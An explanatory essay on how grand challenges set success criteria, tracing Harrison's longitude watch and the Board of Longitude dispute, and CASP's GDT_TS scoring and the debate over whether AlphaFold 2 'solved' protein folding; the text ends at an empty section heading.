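# How scientific grand challenges define success, and who has disputed the claims

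## What is a scientific grand challenge, and what must its rules decide?

A scientific grand challenge is a hard problem that someone names publicly to focus research on it, with or without a prize. Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a challenge has been solved, and these disputes tend to arise from what the organisers wrote down at the start or left out.

Challenges come in three main forms. The simplest is a list of problems. In August 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert told a congress in Paris which problems he thought mathematicians should work on in the coming century. The printed version of his lecture lists 23. An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever first meets stated conditions. Philip III of Spain offered one in 1598 (6,000 ducats and a pension) for a way of finding longitude at sea, and the XPRIZEs are modern examples. In a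 recurring blind assessment, entrants tackle questions without access to the answers, assessors judge the entries without knowing who submitted them, and the organisers repeat the exercise at intervals with new questions. CASP has tested computed protein structures this way every two years since 1994.

### Five things to fix in advance

Whatever form a grand challenge takes, someone has to decide what the exact question is, how to measure an answer, what threshold it must meet, who judges it, and who gets the credit and when.

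Hilbert specified little beyond the question for each of his problems, and sometimes he left even the question unclear. In his sixth problem, he asked for axioms for physics, and it is hard to say what would count as finishing. In his tenth, he asked for a procedure that would tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Seventy years later, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure can exist. Mathematicians count that as a solution, though there would be some room to argue if Hilbert had not said in the same lecture that a proof of impossibility would do.

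A challenge needs a threshold when answers can be more or less accurate, as with a clock or a predicted protein structure, rather than simply correct or incorrect, as with a proof. The sponsor has to set that threshold, often before anyone knows what accuracy is possible. Accuracy also has to be measured against a reference, which can itself be wrong.

Mathematicians used to judge each other's proofs by reading them. They can now hand part of the job to a computer proof checker, a program that verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, follows by fixed rules of logic. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement accurately expresses the original question.

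Credit is often harder to settle than it looks. The sponsor must state whether the winner has to explain the method or may keep it secret, and whether it will pay the prize on the day of the result or after a waiting period, as with the Millennium Prizes in mathematics.

### The criterion and the aim

The success criterion, the written condition for success, is always a stand-in for what the sponsor wants. A government that offers money for a navigation method wants fewer wrecks, but it can't wait thirty years to count them before it pays. So it picks a criterion that it can test soon, on a single entrant, and that should go along with fewer wrecks.

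Meeting the criterion can differ from achieving the aim in two ways. First, an entrant may meet the criterion without achieving the aim. A ship's clock may keep good time on its one test voyage by luck, or the crew may know their longitude exactly and still hit a rock that the chart has in the wrong place. *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) points out that an exact position was more or less useless without accurate sea charts. Second, people may achieve the aim without anyone meeting the criterion. Better charts alone could have saved many ships, but no inventor would have earned any prize money.

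### Parliament's offer of 1714

Sailors in the early eighteenth century could find their latitude from the height of the sun or the pole star, but they had no comparable way of finding their longitude, or how far east or west they were. In 1714 the British Parliament passed an Act offering a reward for a method, now the most famous inducement prize. Parliament stated its aims in the preamble, reproduced in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*: safer and quicker voyages, the preservation of ships and lives, the trade of Great Britain and the honour of the kingdom. It also complained that the known methods were "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice".

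The top reward was £20,000, which the American Institute of Physics's *Book spotlight* (2025) puts at more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman. Parliament named twenty-four influential people as commissioners to judge claims, by the count in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, but gave them no institution to work in. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude*, argue that nobody intended a standing committee, and the commissioners held no recorded meeting until 1737. The "Board of Longitude" developed later, largely out of the dispute described below.

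The threshold had three bands, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* gives in the original wording as distances on a great circle. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. A crew can get local time from the sun, and if they also carry a clock that still shows the time at the port they left, the difference between the two times gives their longitude. Every four minutes of error in the clock puts them one degree out, so half a degree is two minutes of error. The voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks, and two minutes spread over 42 days is a little under 2.9 seconds a day.

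| Reward | Greatest error allowed | Geographical miles | Clock error | Per day over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree | 60 | 4 min | 5.7 s |
| £15,000 | 2/3 degree | 40 | 2 min 40 s | 3.8 s |
| £20,000 | 1/2 degree | 30 | 2 min | 2.9 s |

The best pocket watches of the time were accurate to about a minute a day, according to Betts in *John Harrison (1693–1776) and Lt. Cdr Rupert T. Gould R.N. (1890–1948)*. A watch that drifted that much in the same direction for six weeks would put the ship's calculated longitude off by more than ten degrees, or about 630 miles near the equator.

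A navigator can use a clock that runs fast or slow, as long as it gains or loses the same amount every day, because he or she can correct for the drift. Clockmakers call this steady drift the clock's rate, and the navigator has to know it before setting out. A lot of the later trouble came from this complication.

### Harrison's watch goes to sea

John Harrison was a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. He brought his first large sea clock to London in 1735, and from 1737 the commissioners backed him for more than twenty years while he built two more. Their grants had reached £4,000 by 1760. The third clock took him 19 years. For the official trial he put forward a watch instead, which historians call H4. It was about 13 centimetres across and ticked five times a second.

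His son William took it from Portsmouth to Jamaica in the winter of 1761–62, on a journey of 81 days. Its raw error on arrival was over three minutes, outside the two-minute limit, according to a navigator writing in Ocean Navigator who checked the pamphlet behind the 5.1 seconds that many histories report. The smaller figure appears only after correcting for a rate of 2.66 seconds a day, or about three and a half minutes over the voyage. The rate came from nine days of observations at Portsmouth, but by this account the Harrisons had not declared it to the officials in charge, and it became public only afterwards. If an inventor may choose the correction once the result is known, an inaccurate clock can be made to look accurate.

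Jamaica's longitude was also not accurately known. Charts and seamen's manuals of the early 1760s placed Port Royal between 32 and 60 seconds of time away from its true position, so this uncertainty alone could use up half the allowed error. The commissioners ruled that the watch had not passed. In a furious pamphlet of 1767, Harrison wrote that they had refused to let him name someone to check the computations and had refused to give him a copy. By his account, he saw the three computations three years later and found two of them inconclusive and the third in his favour.

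The next trial, to Barbados in 1764, went much better. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne sailed ahead to determine the island's longitude from observations of Jupiter's moons. H4 arrived after about seven weeks with an error of 39.2 seconds, or 9.8 miles, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude found*. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives 38.4 seconds and 9.6 miles. Either figure is about a third of the 30 miles that the strictest band allowed. Maskelyne's longitude for the island was itself 8.77 miles off the modern value, according to *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* (1966). Even if the two errors added up, the total would be under 19 miles, so the watch clearly passed, and the Board agreed.

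### Why the Board held back half the money

The Board then declined to recommend the full £20,000. Parliament had asked for a method "Practicable and Useful at Sea" but had made a single voyage the test, and the commissioners doubted that one voyage could establish this. The watch might have performed well by luck, or Harrison might have been the only person who could make one. He had not yet given them a detailed account of how it worked, so they could not tell whether moderately competent makers could produce it in numbers, at a reasonable cost and in a reasonable time. Oxford University Press' *The historian and the longitude* (2017) is a useful corrective to the version of the story popular since Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995), in which a lone genius faces a jealous establishment.

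In February 1765 they proposed splitting the reward, and Parliament made the split law that May. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, Harrison would get £10,000 for demonstrating the principles of the watch and the remainder, less what he had already received, once it was clear that other makers could produce similar watches.

Harrison answered in a 1767 pamphlet, *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*. He rests most of his case on the text of the Act, in which Parliament had fixed the final test in 1714. In a footnote he asks why anyone bothered to specify a trial if the commissioners had a general power to add more. He adds that before the Barbados voyage his son had asked for a written promise that success would bring the reward, and that Lord Sandwich, then presiding, told him such a promise would be mere tautology.

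Harrison argued that others could copy his watch. He had explained it under oath to a panel of six men and Maskelyne, and one of the watchmakers among them had told the House of Commons that he could make these watches as well as Harrison could. Harrison expected the price to fall to about £100 each within a few years as workmen learned to make the separate parts. He did not see why he should have to teach "every indifferent Workman in the Nation" at his own expense. He also argued that testing more watches he had made himself would prove only that a man who had made one could make another, which is a good objection to the test the Board eventually chose.

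His best complaint is about the new terms. In 1765 Parliament replaced a criterion that was too narrow with one that had no threshold. He had to make more watches and prove them to the commissioners' satisfaction, but the law did not specify how many watches or what kind of trial. By his account, it took him seven months to get a number from the commissioners and another eleven to get a trial, which consisted of ten months in Maskelyne's keeping at Greenwich and then two aboard a ship at anchor.

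Maskelyne, who became Astronomer Royal in 1765, was an awkward choice of examiner because he favoured a rival method that used the moon's distance from the sun and stars as a clock. Harrison accused him of having money at stake in that method, though the historian writing for Oxford University Press thinks posterity has maligned Maskelyne without justification. When Maskelyne tested H4 at Greenwich from May 1766, it gained nearly 20 seconds a day at first. He concluded that it could not be relied on to keep longitude within a degree over a six-week voyage, though he called it a useful and valuable invention. Harrison replied that he had altered the rate while experimenting on the watch, and that Maskelyne should have measured the new rate first. He said that, after allowing for a gain of 16.9 seconds a day, the watch stayed within the limits over any six weeks, leaving out hard frost and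 positions no ship would put it in. His objection about the rate is sound, but he took his figure from the same record he was correcting, chose which stretches to leave out, and told readers he would not trouble them with the calculations.

### How it ended

The Board had meanwhile paid another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, to copy H4. He finished in 1769, and both Harrisons thought the copy even more beautifully made than the original. James Cook took it on his second and third voyages and called it his "trusty friend". This showed that another maker could reproduce the watch, as Harrison had always said. But the copy cost £500, five times Harrison's estimate, and Betts reckons that fifty of them would have cost as much as a large warship. The Board's doubts about whether the fleet could use such watches were therefore reasonable.

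Harrison never satisfied the new terms. He built another watch, H5, and appealed to George III, who tested it at his private observatory in 1772. The watch performed very well, and the king promised his support. The following year Parliament voted Harrison the money directly, as a bounty, without requiring another trial. He received £23,065 in all, including expenses. This was more than the top reward, but he still complained that he had been underpaid.

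Later writers disagree about who was right. Gould, the naval officer who restored Harrison's clocks between the wars, holds that the second £10,000 was Harrison's "legally and morally" more than ten years before he got it (Gould, 1995). *Law and Longitude*, which considers how a court might have ruled, finds that the Board read the statute reasonably and that the popular story is unfair to it. Harrison seems to have had the better argument about the trial, and the Board the better one about the purpose. Both could cite the Act, because Parliament had included both conditions without saying what should happen if a method met one but not the other. It is harder to excuse the Board for pressing its doubts about a single voyage only after the watch had made one successfully.

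Parliament rewrote the criteria for the rewards in 1773–74, after Harrison had been paid, according to Cambridge Digital Library. The practical solution came from several sources over the following decades. John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw produced simpler chronometers that other workshops could make in quantity. Betts thinks they built extensively on Harrison's ideas, while the Oxford University Press historian stresses how different their design was. The lunar method stayed in use alongside the clocks, despite Harrison's objections. He had argued that the moon was too close to the sun to observe for six days in every month, and that for thirteen more the method needed star sightings nobody could make accurately from a ship. On Cook's voyages, Schaffer writes, the navigator relied on estimated speed and heading from day to day, took a fix with the sea clock every few weeks, and occasionally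 used the moon to reset the watch. This combination got the ships home, but no single inventor could have claimed the reward for it.

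## How does CASP decide whether a predicted protein structure is right?

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests a method on dozens of proteins, whereas the commissioners had two voyages by which to judge Harrison's watch. It has used the same main score since 1998, but it has no official threshold for success, and this began to matter in 2020.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, and its sequence is the order of those amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Every residue contributes the same few atoms to the chain's backbone and has a side chain that depends on its kind. The side chain is attached to a backbone atom called the alpha carbon. Each residue has one alpha carbon, so a list of their positions traces the path of the backbone through space. Neighbouring alpha carbons are about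 3.8 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and an atom is one or two ångströms wide).

Most protein chains fold into a compact shape, and the protein's work in the cell depends on that shape. Researchers determine it experimentally, mainly by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, imaging many frozen copies in an electron microscope (cryo-EM), or using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to measure which atoms sit near each other in solution. The result, called an experimental structure, is a set of atomic positions that researchers have fitted to the measurements, sometimes after years of work. Sequences are much easier to obtain, because researchers can read them from DNA. In late 2020, databases held about 180 million sequences but only around 170,000 structures, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), an announcement by DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent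 company. Structure prediction, or computing the shape from the sequence, would close that gap if it worked.

### Why the test has to be blind

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in structure prediction, but their methods did much worse on real problems. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues suspect that some of the reported successes were "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who knows the right answer can keep adjusting a program until it gives that answer, without learning how it will do on the next protein.

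John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues founded CASP in 1994 to test how well methods for predicting protein structure worked. In the first round, predictions were essentially random when a protein had no relative of known structure. The New York Times headlined its report on the second round "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one of the assessors joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed".

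### One round from start to finish

The organisers ask experimental laboratories for proteins, called targets, whose structures they have solved but not published, or are about to solve. The organisers send out only the sequences. Research teams usually have three weeks to return a structure, and servers that run without human help have 72 hours. An entrant can submit five models of each target but must say which it considers best. Each model includes the entrant's estimate of the error at each atom.

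Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Afterwards everyone meets at a conference, and the organisers make all the models and analyses public. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that 97 research groups tested 215 methods and submitted over 67,000 predictions in CASP14, the 2020 round. These methods were not all independent, because teams can borrow from public servers. Lupas and colleagues found that, for one target, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups had submitted a structure from the same server, occasionally with minor changes.

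The organisers split large proteins into domains, compact parts that can fold more or less on their own, and score most of these separately. They also sort the targets by how much help a predictor could get from known structures. Related proteins usually keep the same overall shape even when their sequences differ greatly, so a predictor who finds a relative in the public database can use its structure as a template. Kinch (2021) sorted the 96 scoring units of CASP14 into 27 easy template targets, 31 hard template targets, 15 borderline cases and 23 free-modelling targets, which have no detectable relative among the known structures.

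### How the score works

To compare a prediction with an experimental structure, a program lays one over the other, turning and shifting it without bending it until as many alpha carbons as possible line up. It then counts how many lie close to their experimental positions. CASP's main score, GDT_TS (short for global distance test, total score), is the average of four such counts:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

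Here Px is the percentage of residues whose alpha carbon lies within x ångströms of its experimental position after this superposition.

Suppose a model of an invented 100-residue protein puts 70 alpha carbons within 1 Å of the right place, 88 within 2 Å, 96 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å. The score is (70 + 88 + 96 + 98) / 4 = 88. Because the counts are cumulative, a residue earns full credit if it is within 1 Å, three quarters if it is within 2 Å, half within 4 Å, a quarter within 8 Å, and nothing beyond that.

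Biologists more often use the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD, which is the square root of the average squared error. One badly predicted stretch can dominate the RMSD. Suppose a second model of the same protein has 90 residues within half an ångström of their correct positions, but its last ten form a tail 30 Å from where it should be. The model's GDT_TS is 90, but its RMSD, with the two structures superimposed in the same way, is about 9.5 Å, which would normally suggest a worthless model. For most of CASP's history, the models were poor enough for this to matter a great deal.

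Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A largely random model scores about 20. A score of 50 means that the overall fold is right, and 70 means that the backbone is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, the finer details start to be correct as well.

### What the score leaves out

GDT_TS uses only the alpha carbons, so a model with every side chain out of place could still score 100. Such a model would be of little use for designing a drug, which has to fit among the side chains. Precision finer than 1 Å also doesn't raise the score. Assessors therefore also use other measures, including one for side chains and GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS that halves all four distance cutoffs.

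The calculation also assumes that each protein has one correct shape. Some proteins flex, and parts of others never settle into a fixed shape. A prediction that matches one of a protein's real shapes may still lose points because the experimenters recorded a different one.

CASP's main category also leaves out binding partners. Many proteins work in groups, or hold a metal atom or some other small molecule that changes their shape, but entrants predict a single chain from its sequence and get no credit for working out what it binds. CASP tests complexes of several proteins in a separate category, where progress in 2020 was small.

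### Where the threshold of 90 came from

A prediction is usually considered successful if its GDT_TS is about 90 or higher. According to DeepMind, Moult said that a score around 90 is informally considered competitive with experiment. For each round of CASP, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, including Moult, plotted the best score on every target against the target's difficulty and drew a trend line. For the easiest targets, where predictors could rely on a close relative of known structure, the lines from earlier rounds met the axis at about 90. They took this as roughly the best agreement to expect, given the errors in the experimental structures.

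This argument for 90 is slightly indirect, since earlier methods might have stalled there because of a shared weakness. The trend line for 2020 starts at about 95, so 90 was not a ceiling. Lupas and colleagues, assessors in the same round, set the bar for experimental accuracy above 95. The threshold is best understood as the range of scores where it becomes hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from an error in the prediction or in the experiment.

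There is good evidence that when a prediction and an experiment disagree, the experiment is sometimes at fault. Nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to judge Harrison's first trial properly, and CASP's reference structures have a similar problem. The best models in 2020 agreed less well with blurrier X-ray structures than with sharp ones, and even less well with cryo-EM structures. In a crystal, neighbouring copies of a protein can also press its loops into shapes that they would not have in a cell. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, looked at seven targets where the best models disagreed with experiment over small regions, and found that 64 of the 105 residues in those regions were close to a neighbouring copy. That figure would be more informative alongside the same share for correctly predicted residues, because much of a protein's surface touches its neighbours in a crystal anyway.

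*High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a clearer case. One laboratory had supplied an unfinished target structure in which at least ten residues had improbable backbone geometry. At one of these residues, two distances between atoms were stretched, which the laboratory's own data did not support. The best prediction had none of these faults, and the laboratory's final version no longer had the stretched distances. A model that got these details right would lose points when scored against the unfinished structure.

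The organisers can't say how much of the remaining disagreement comes from experimental error, which is a convenient excuse for poor predictions. The hardest proteins to predict also tended to have the poorest experimental data, so lower scores on those targets could be due to either the prediction or the measurement.

### The results of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered in 2018, in CASP13, with a neural network called AlphaFold. Deep learning improved results across the field that year, and scores for the best models of the hardest targets rose from around 40 to over 60. AlphaFold came first, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

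CASP ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores over all the targets. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model beats the average entry for the same target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives the totals for 2018, and CASP's *TS Analysis* gives those for 2020, when David Baker's group was the runner-up. Z-scores only compare entrants with each other, so the table also includes two measures of agreement with experiment. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) averages GDT_TS over the 38 free-modelling and borderline targets. *Protein Structure Prediction* uses the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A TM-score above 0.5 usually indicates the right fold.

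| Round | Measure | DeepMind | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Summed z-score, free modelling | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| 2018 | Summed z-score, free modelling and borderline | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| 2020 | Summed z-score, 92 domains | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| 2020 | Average GDT_TS, 38 hardest targets | 84.6 | 66.5 (best of all other groups on each target) |
| 2020 | Average TM-score, 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 2020 | Average TM-score, 23 free-modelling targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |

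The 2020 system, AlphaFold 2, had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on free-modelling targets. The best model scored above 90 for about two thirds of the targets, and it was nearly always AlphaFold 2's. Another group scored higher than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. Moult told the conference that the problem was solved for single protein chains, though not everyone agreed with the word "solved".

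AlphaFold 2's free-modelling median is below 90, so it missed the informal threshold on more than half of the hardest targets. Its overall median is 92.4, so it would also miss the stricter threshold of 95 on more than half of all targets. DeepMind's chart of free-modelling medians uses the best of each team's five models, which nobody can identify without knowing the experimental structure. But Kinch and colleagues used only the model that each group had named as its best, and AlphaFold 2 still scored above 70 on 33 of the 38 hardest targets and above 90 on 14. These qualifications don't come close to explaining its 18-point lead over the best of everyone else.

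The other groups had improved as well. Baker's method, the runner-up in 2020, was more accurate than the AlphaFold that had won in 2018.

### Was it an artefact?

The organisers measured the difficulty of the 2020 targets and found them harder than those of the previous few rounds, and the other groups' modest scores also suggest that they were hard. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose own work AlphaFold 2 had partly made obsolete, says in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had worried the targets might be easy. He had also wondered whether a high median might hide some very bad predictions, but only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Of those five targets, two were NMR structures and three were parts of larger complexes.

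The choice of score could also have favored the winner, especially since the assessors choose a ranking formula in each round. Kinch and colleagues therefore ranked the groups again using other formulas and 20 individual scores. The only changes they report are in second place and below. AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on a score for side chains, which GDT_TS does not measure. On seven hard targets with sharp experimental data, it averaged 62.6 for side chains, while the next best group averaged 29.8.

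At an online meeting in August 2020, the CASP assessors were looking at models from group 427, which they did not yet know was DeepMind. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas and his colleagues could check for cheating with a receptor protein, Af1503. They had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade without being able to work out its structure, so nobody could have leaked it.

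The test relied on molecular replacement, a method for estimating information that X-ray detectors don't record. A detector records the strength of each diffracted ray but not its phase, the position of the wave's crests, and crystallographers need both to compute where the atoms are. They can get approximate phases by placing a model of a similar shape in the crystal. If the model is close enough, these phases produce a readable map of the protein, including parts missing from the model. A model with roughly the right fold usually isn't close enough.

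AlphaFold 2's model of the receptor scored about 80 once there was a structure to compare it with, and the next best groups scored about 55. Lupas's group first tried to solve the structure using the whole model, but this failed because DeepMind had predicted a single chain and the receptor has two. When they used one piece of the model instead, the rest of the protein showed up clearly in the map.

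For seven targets, including this one, the laboratories had data but no structure, and the organisers sent them AlphaFold 2's models. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) reports that the models helped to solve four. Poor data seems to have been the problem with the other three. The AlphaFold 2 team is among the paper's authors, but the experimenters wrote the accounts of their own proteins, and it is hard to present a model as a success if it fails in molecular replacement.

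The four cases differ in strength. The group working on FoxB, a bacterial protein involved in taking up iron, had traced 60 to 70 per cent of the backbone and then got stuck for a year. They tried more than 30 models from CASP's servers, many with the correct overall fold, and none worked until they tried AlphaFold 2's. That model even had the right amino acids in position to hold FoxB's two haem groups (the iron-containing molecules it needs to function), although it did not include the haems themselves.

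The other two laboratories needed less help. One had already built about 90 per cent of its structure, an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The other was studying Sia24, an enzyme that cuts sugars, and thought it would probably have solved the structure eventually with older methods. AlphaFold 2 also made a mistake on the viral enzyme that scoring by domain can hide. In one of the enzyme's five chains, it predicted both domains correctly but got the link between them wrong, so the domains pointed in the wrong directions relative to each other.

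In another case, the prediction led researchers to correct a structure they thought they had finished. Osnat Herzberg's group had solved part of a viral tail protein, but the X-ray map contained a strong patch of density that their model did not explain. AlphaFold 2's model differed from theirs at two neighbouring prolines, a kind of amino acid that can join the chain in either of two geometries. When the group changed both prolines to the predicted geometry, a stretch of 20 residues shifted along the chain and a different amino acid moved into the unexplained density. This removed the discrepancy, so the group's own data fit the prediction better than their original structure.

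The lowest scores of the round also need careful interpretation. On T1029, a small protein that a laboratory had solved by NMR, the best model from any group scored only 47 on GDT_TS, according to *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14*. Gaetano Montelione's group went back to the NMR measurements and found that the best predicted structures fitted them better than the experimental structure did. Another NMR target, T1027, moves so much that the best predictions may show one of the several shapes it takes.

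## Did AlphaFold solve protein folding?

Scientists use "protein folding" to refer to three problems, and AlphaFold 2 largely solved one of them, computing the final shape of a single protein chain from its sequence. It did not explain how a real chain reaches that shape or which forces determine it, and most of the scientists who assessed the results never claimed that it did. Much of the argument since 2020 arises because the three problems share a name. People also disagree about how accurate the predictions are and what the program has learned, and researchers have been able to test both.

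### How the claim grew

CASP's organisers announced the results on 30 November 2020. Their press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), said that AlphaFold could determine the shape of "many proteins". One organiser, Andriy Kryshtafovych, called the problem "largely solved for single proteins", and a footnote explained that the targets did not include complexes of several proteins. Moult was vaguer, telling Nature's reporter Ewen Callaway, "In some sense the problem is solved." Callaway's story, which also appeared in Scientific American as *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, also covered the program's trouble with complexes and its poor match to NMR structures. At the end of the conference, Moult limited his claim to single protein chains, and the assessors repeated that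 limited claim.

DeepMind titled its announcement "AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology" and wrote that CASP's organisers had recognised AlphaFold as a solution. It defined the protein folding problem as working out what shapes proteins fold into, which is a fair description of what CASP tests. But it also quoted Moult describing the problem as "how do proteins fold up", which most readers would take as a question about the process. Near the end, DeepMind listed complexes, interactions with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and the precise positions of side chains as things still to learn about. In a comment for the same announcement, Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, more cautiously called the work "a stunning advance on the protein-folding problem".

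The headlines left out the qualifiers "largely" and "for single proteins". MIT Technology Review published *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), and CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, published *Artificial intelligence solves 50-year-old biology mystery*. Advanced Science News' *DeepMind solves 50-year-old challenge in predicting protein folding* (2020) described the problem correctly in its first paragraph, but its headline referred to predicting folding instead of predicting shape. CASP was partly responsible, since it had put "solution" in its own title and quoted the biologist Janet Thornton on the mystery of how proteins fold.

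Specialists also dropped the qualifications. In *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi wrote that the organisers had announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem. They kept the quotation marks around "solved" but omitted the limit to single protein chains, even though AlQuraishi had carefully distinguished prediction from folding on his blog months earlier. In BioXFEL's *Structural biology is solved* (January 2022), the structural biologists Ourmazd, Moffat and Lattman credited AlphaFold and a similar program with "solving the 60-year-old problem of protein folding".

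### Three questions with one name

The first question is which physical forces fix a protein's shape. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a purified enzyme, ribonuclease, could fold in salty water with nothing else from the cell present. Its amino acid sequence must therefore contain the information needed to fold it. The experiment did not reveal the rule that turns a sequence into a shape, and *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet defined such a folding code. AlphaFold also does not explain why only some sequences fold.

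The second question is how a chain finds its shape so quickly. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that it can't be trying every possibility. He estimated that a typical protein has 10^300 possible shapes. To get a number of that size, take a chain of 150 residues, each with two backbone angles that can rotate, and let each of the 300 angles take ten values. A much more cautious count leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that a chain has only 100 residues and each has only three possible positions:

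3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47 shapes

If the chain changed shape 10^13 times a second, roughly the rate at which atoms vibrate, it would need about 5 × 10^34 seconds to go through every possible shape. That is far longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds.

The usual answer is that stability guides the search. If a partly correct shape is more stable than a wrong one, the chain tends to keep what it has already got right. In the extreme case where each residue could settle independently, 100 residues with three positions each would need at most 300 trials. The number of sensible shapes is also much smaller than Levinthal's count suggests. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, point out that compact proteins consist mostly of two regular structures, the helix and the strand. A protein of 129 residues has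 about ten such segments, so there are 2^10 (1,024) ways to choose a helix or a strand for each, before counting the ways loops can connect them.

Researchers still disagree about the route a protein takes to its final shape. Some think chains can reach it by many different paths, which they picture as a funnel. Others think small units of the protein, called foldons, lock into place step by step along a definite path.

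The third question is how to compute the shape from the sequence. CASP tests only this question, so explaining the forces or describing the route doesn't raise an entrant's score.

A program can answer the third question without imitating nature. Sosnick, a biophysicist who co-supervised Jumper's doctorate before Jumper led the AlphaFold team, explains in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper* how AlphaFold 2 does this. It starts with what he calls a "residue gas", in which each residue moves separately and the backbone joins up only after the residues have found their places. A real chain stays connected, and it can get stuck because it can't pass through itself. Sosnick calls AlphaFold 2's procedure nonphysical but highly efficient.

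### Does a solution have to explain anything?

Scientists at Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, responded to DeepMind in *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance*. They praised the prediction of a protein's dominant structure but argued that how proteins get there remains unsolved. Chen and colleagues compare AlphaFold to watching only the final scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. They also draw a comparison with astronomy, where Tycho Brahe's observations led to Kepler's laws, which Newton later explained with his theory of gravity. They think protein science has reached Kepler's stage and still needs a theory that explains its findings, as Newton's did for Kepler's laws.

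In a letter to Science in February 2022, the structural biologists Peter Moore, Wayne Hendrickson, Richard Henderson and Axel Brunger defined solving the protein folding problem as predicting structures accurately "from first principles based on the underlying physics and chemistry". AlphaFold fails by this definition, however accurate it becomes, because it learns from databases of known structures and related sequences.

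Lupas and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection in 2021. They thought that whether a solution must bring understanding, or work from a single sequence alone, was a matter of semantics. They considered the basic problem solved for most proteins, provided that the program has access to its databases and the protein folds. They considered the wider problem unsolved because a protein's sequence also determines its folding path, how it changes shape and what it binds, and AlphaFold 2 covered none of these.

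The two sides agree on most of the facts. Sosnick co-wrote the paper by Chen and colleagues, and a year later he wrote that the structure prediction challenge was "effectively solved" while dynamics and thermodynamics remained open. Gregory Bowman, who directs Folding@home, co-wrote *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (Agard, Bowman and colleagues, 2022). Neither man contradicts himself, because predicting a protein's structure is a different problem from explaining its dynamics and thermodynamics.

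This part of the dispute is about wording, but the wording can affect research funding. Someone who hears that "protein folding" is solved might reasonably conclude that nobody needs to pay for research on the other two questions. Researchers had long cared about structure prediction partly because they expected it to help them understand how proteins fold. AlphaFold met CASP's criterion without providing that understanding, which CASP had never required.

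In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi carefully defends the word "solved". He lists five problems that people call protein folding: predicting a single domain, a whole chain, a complex, a protein's main alternative shapes, and the path by which it folds. He thinks AlphaFold 2 solved a version of the whole-chain problem. By his account, it could predict the structure of a single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90 per cent of the time, provided it was given a list of related sequences and the chain needed no metal, helper molecule or partner to take its shape.

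AlQuraishi used "solved" despite these exceptions because he distinguished engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, experts know what has to be done, even if doing it takes enormous effort, while in a scientific problem nobody yet knows how to reach a solution. By that standard, he thought predicting complexes had become an engineering problem, predicting alternative shapes might have become one, and working out the folding path was still firmly a scientific problem. His definition is generous to the winner, since he accepts that some of the remaining cases could take more work than the core problem did. It also depends on a forecast that known methods would solve those cases, which nobody could check in December 2020. He half wished that nobody had used the word "solved", because it had raised tempers without advancing the discussion.

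### Are the predictions as good as experiments?

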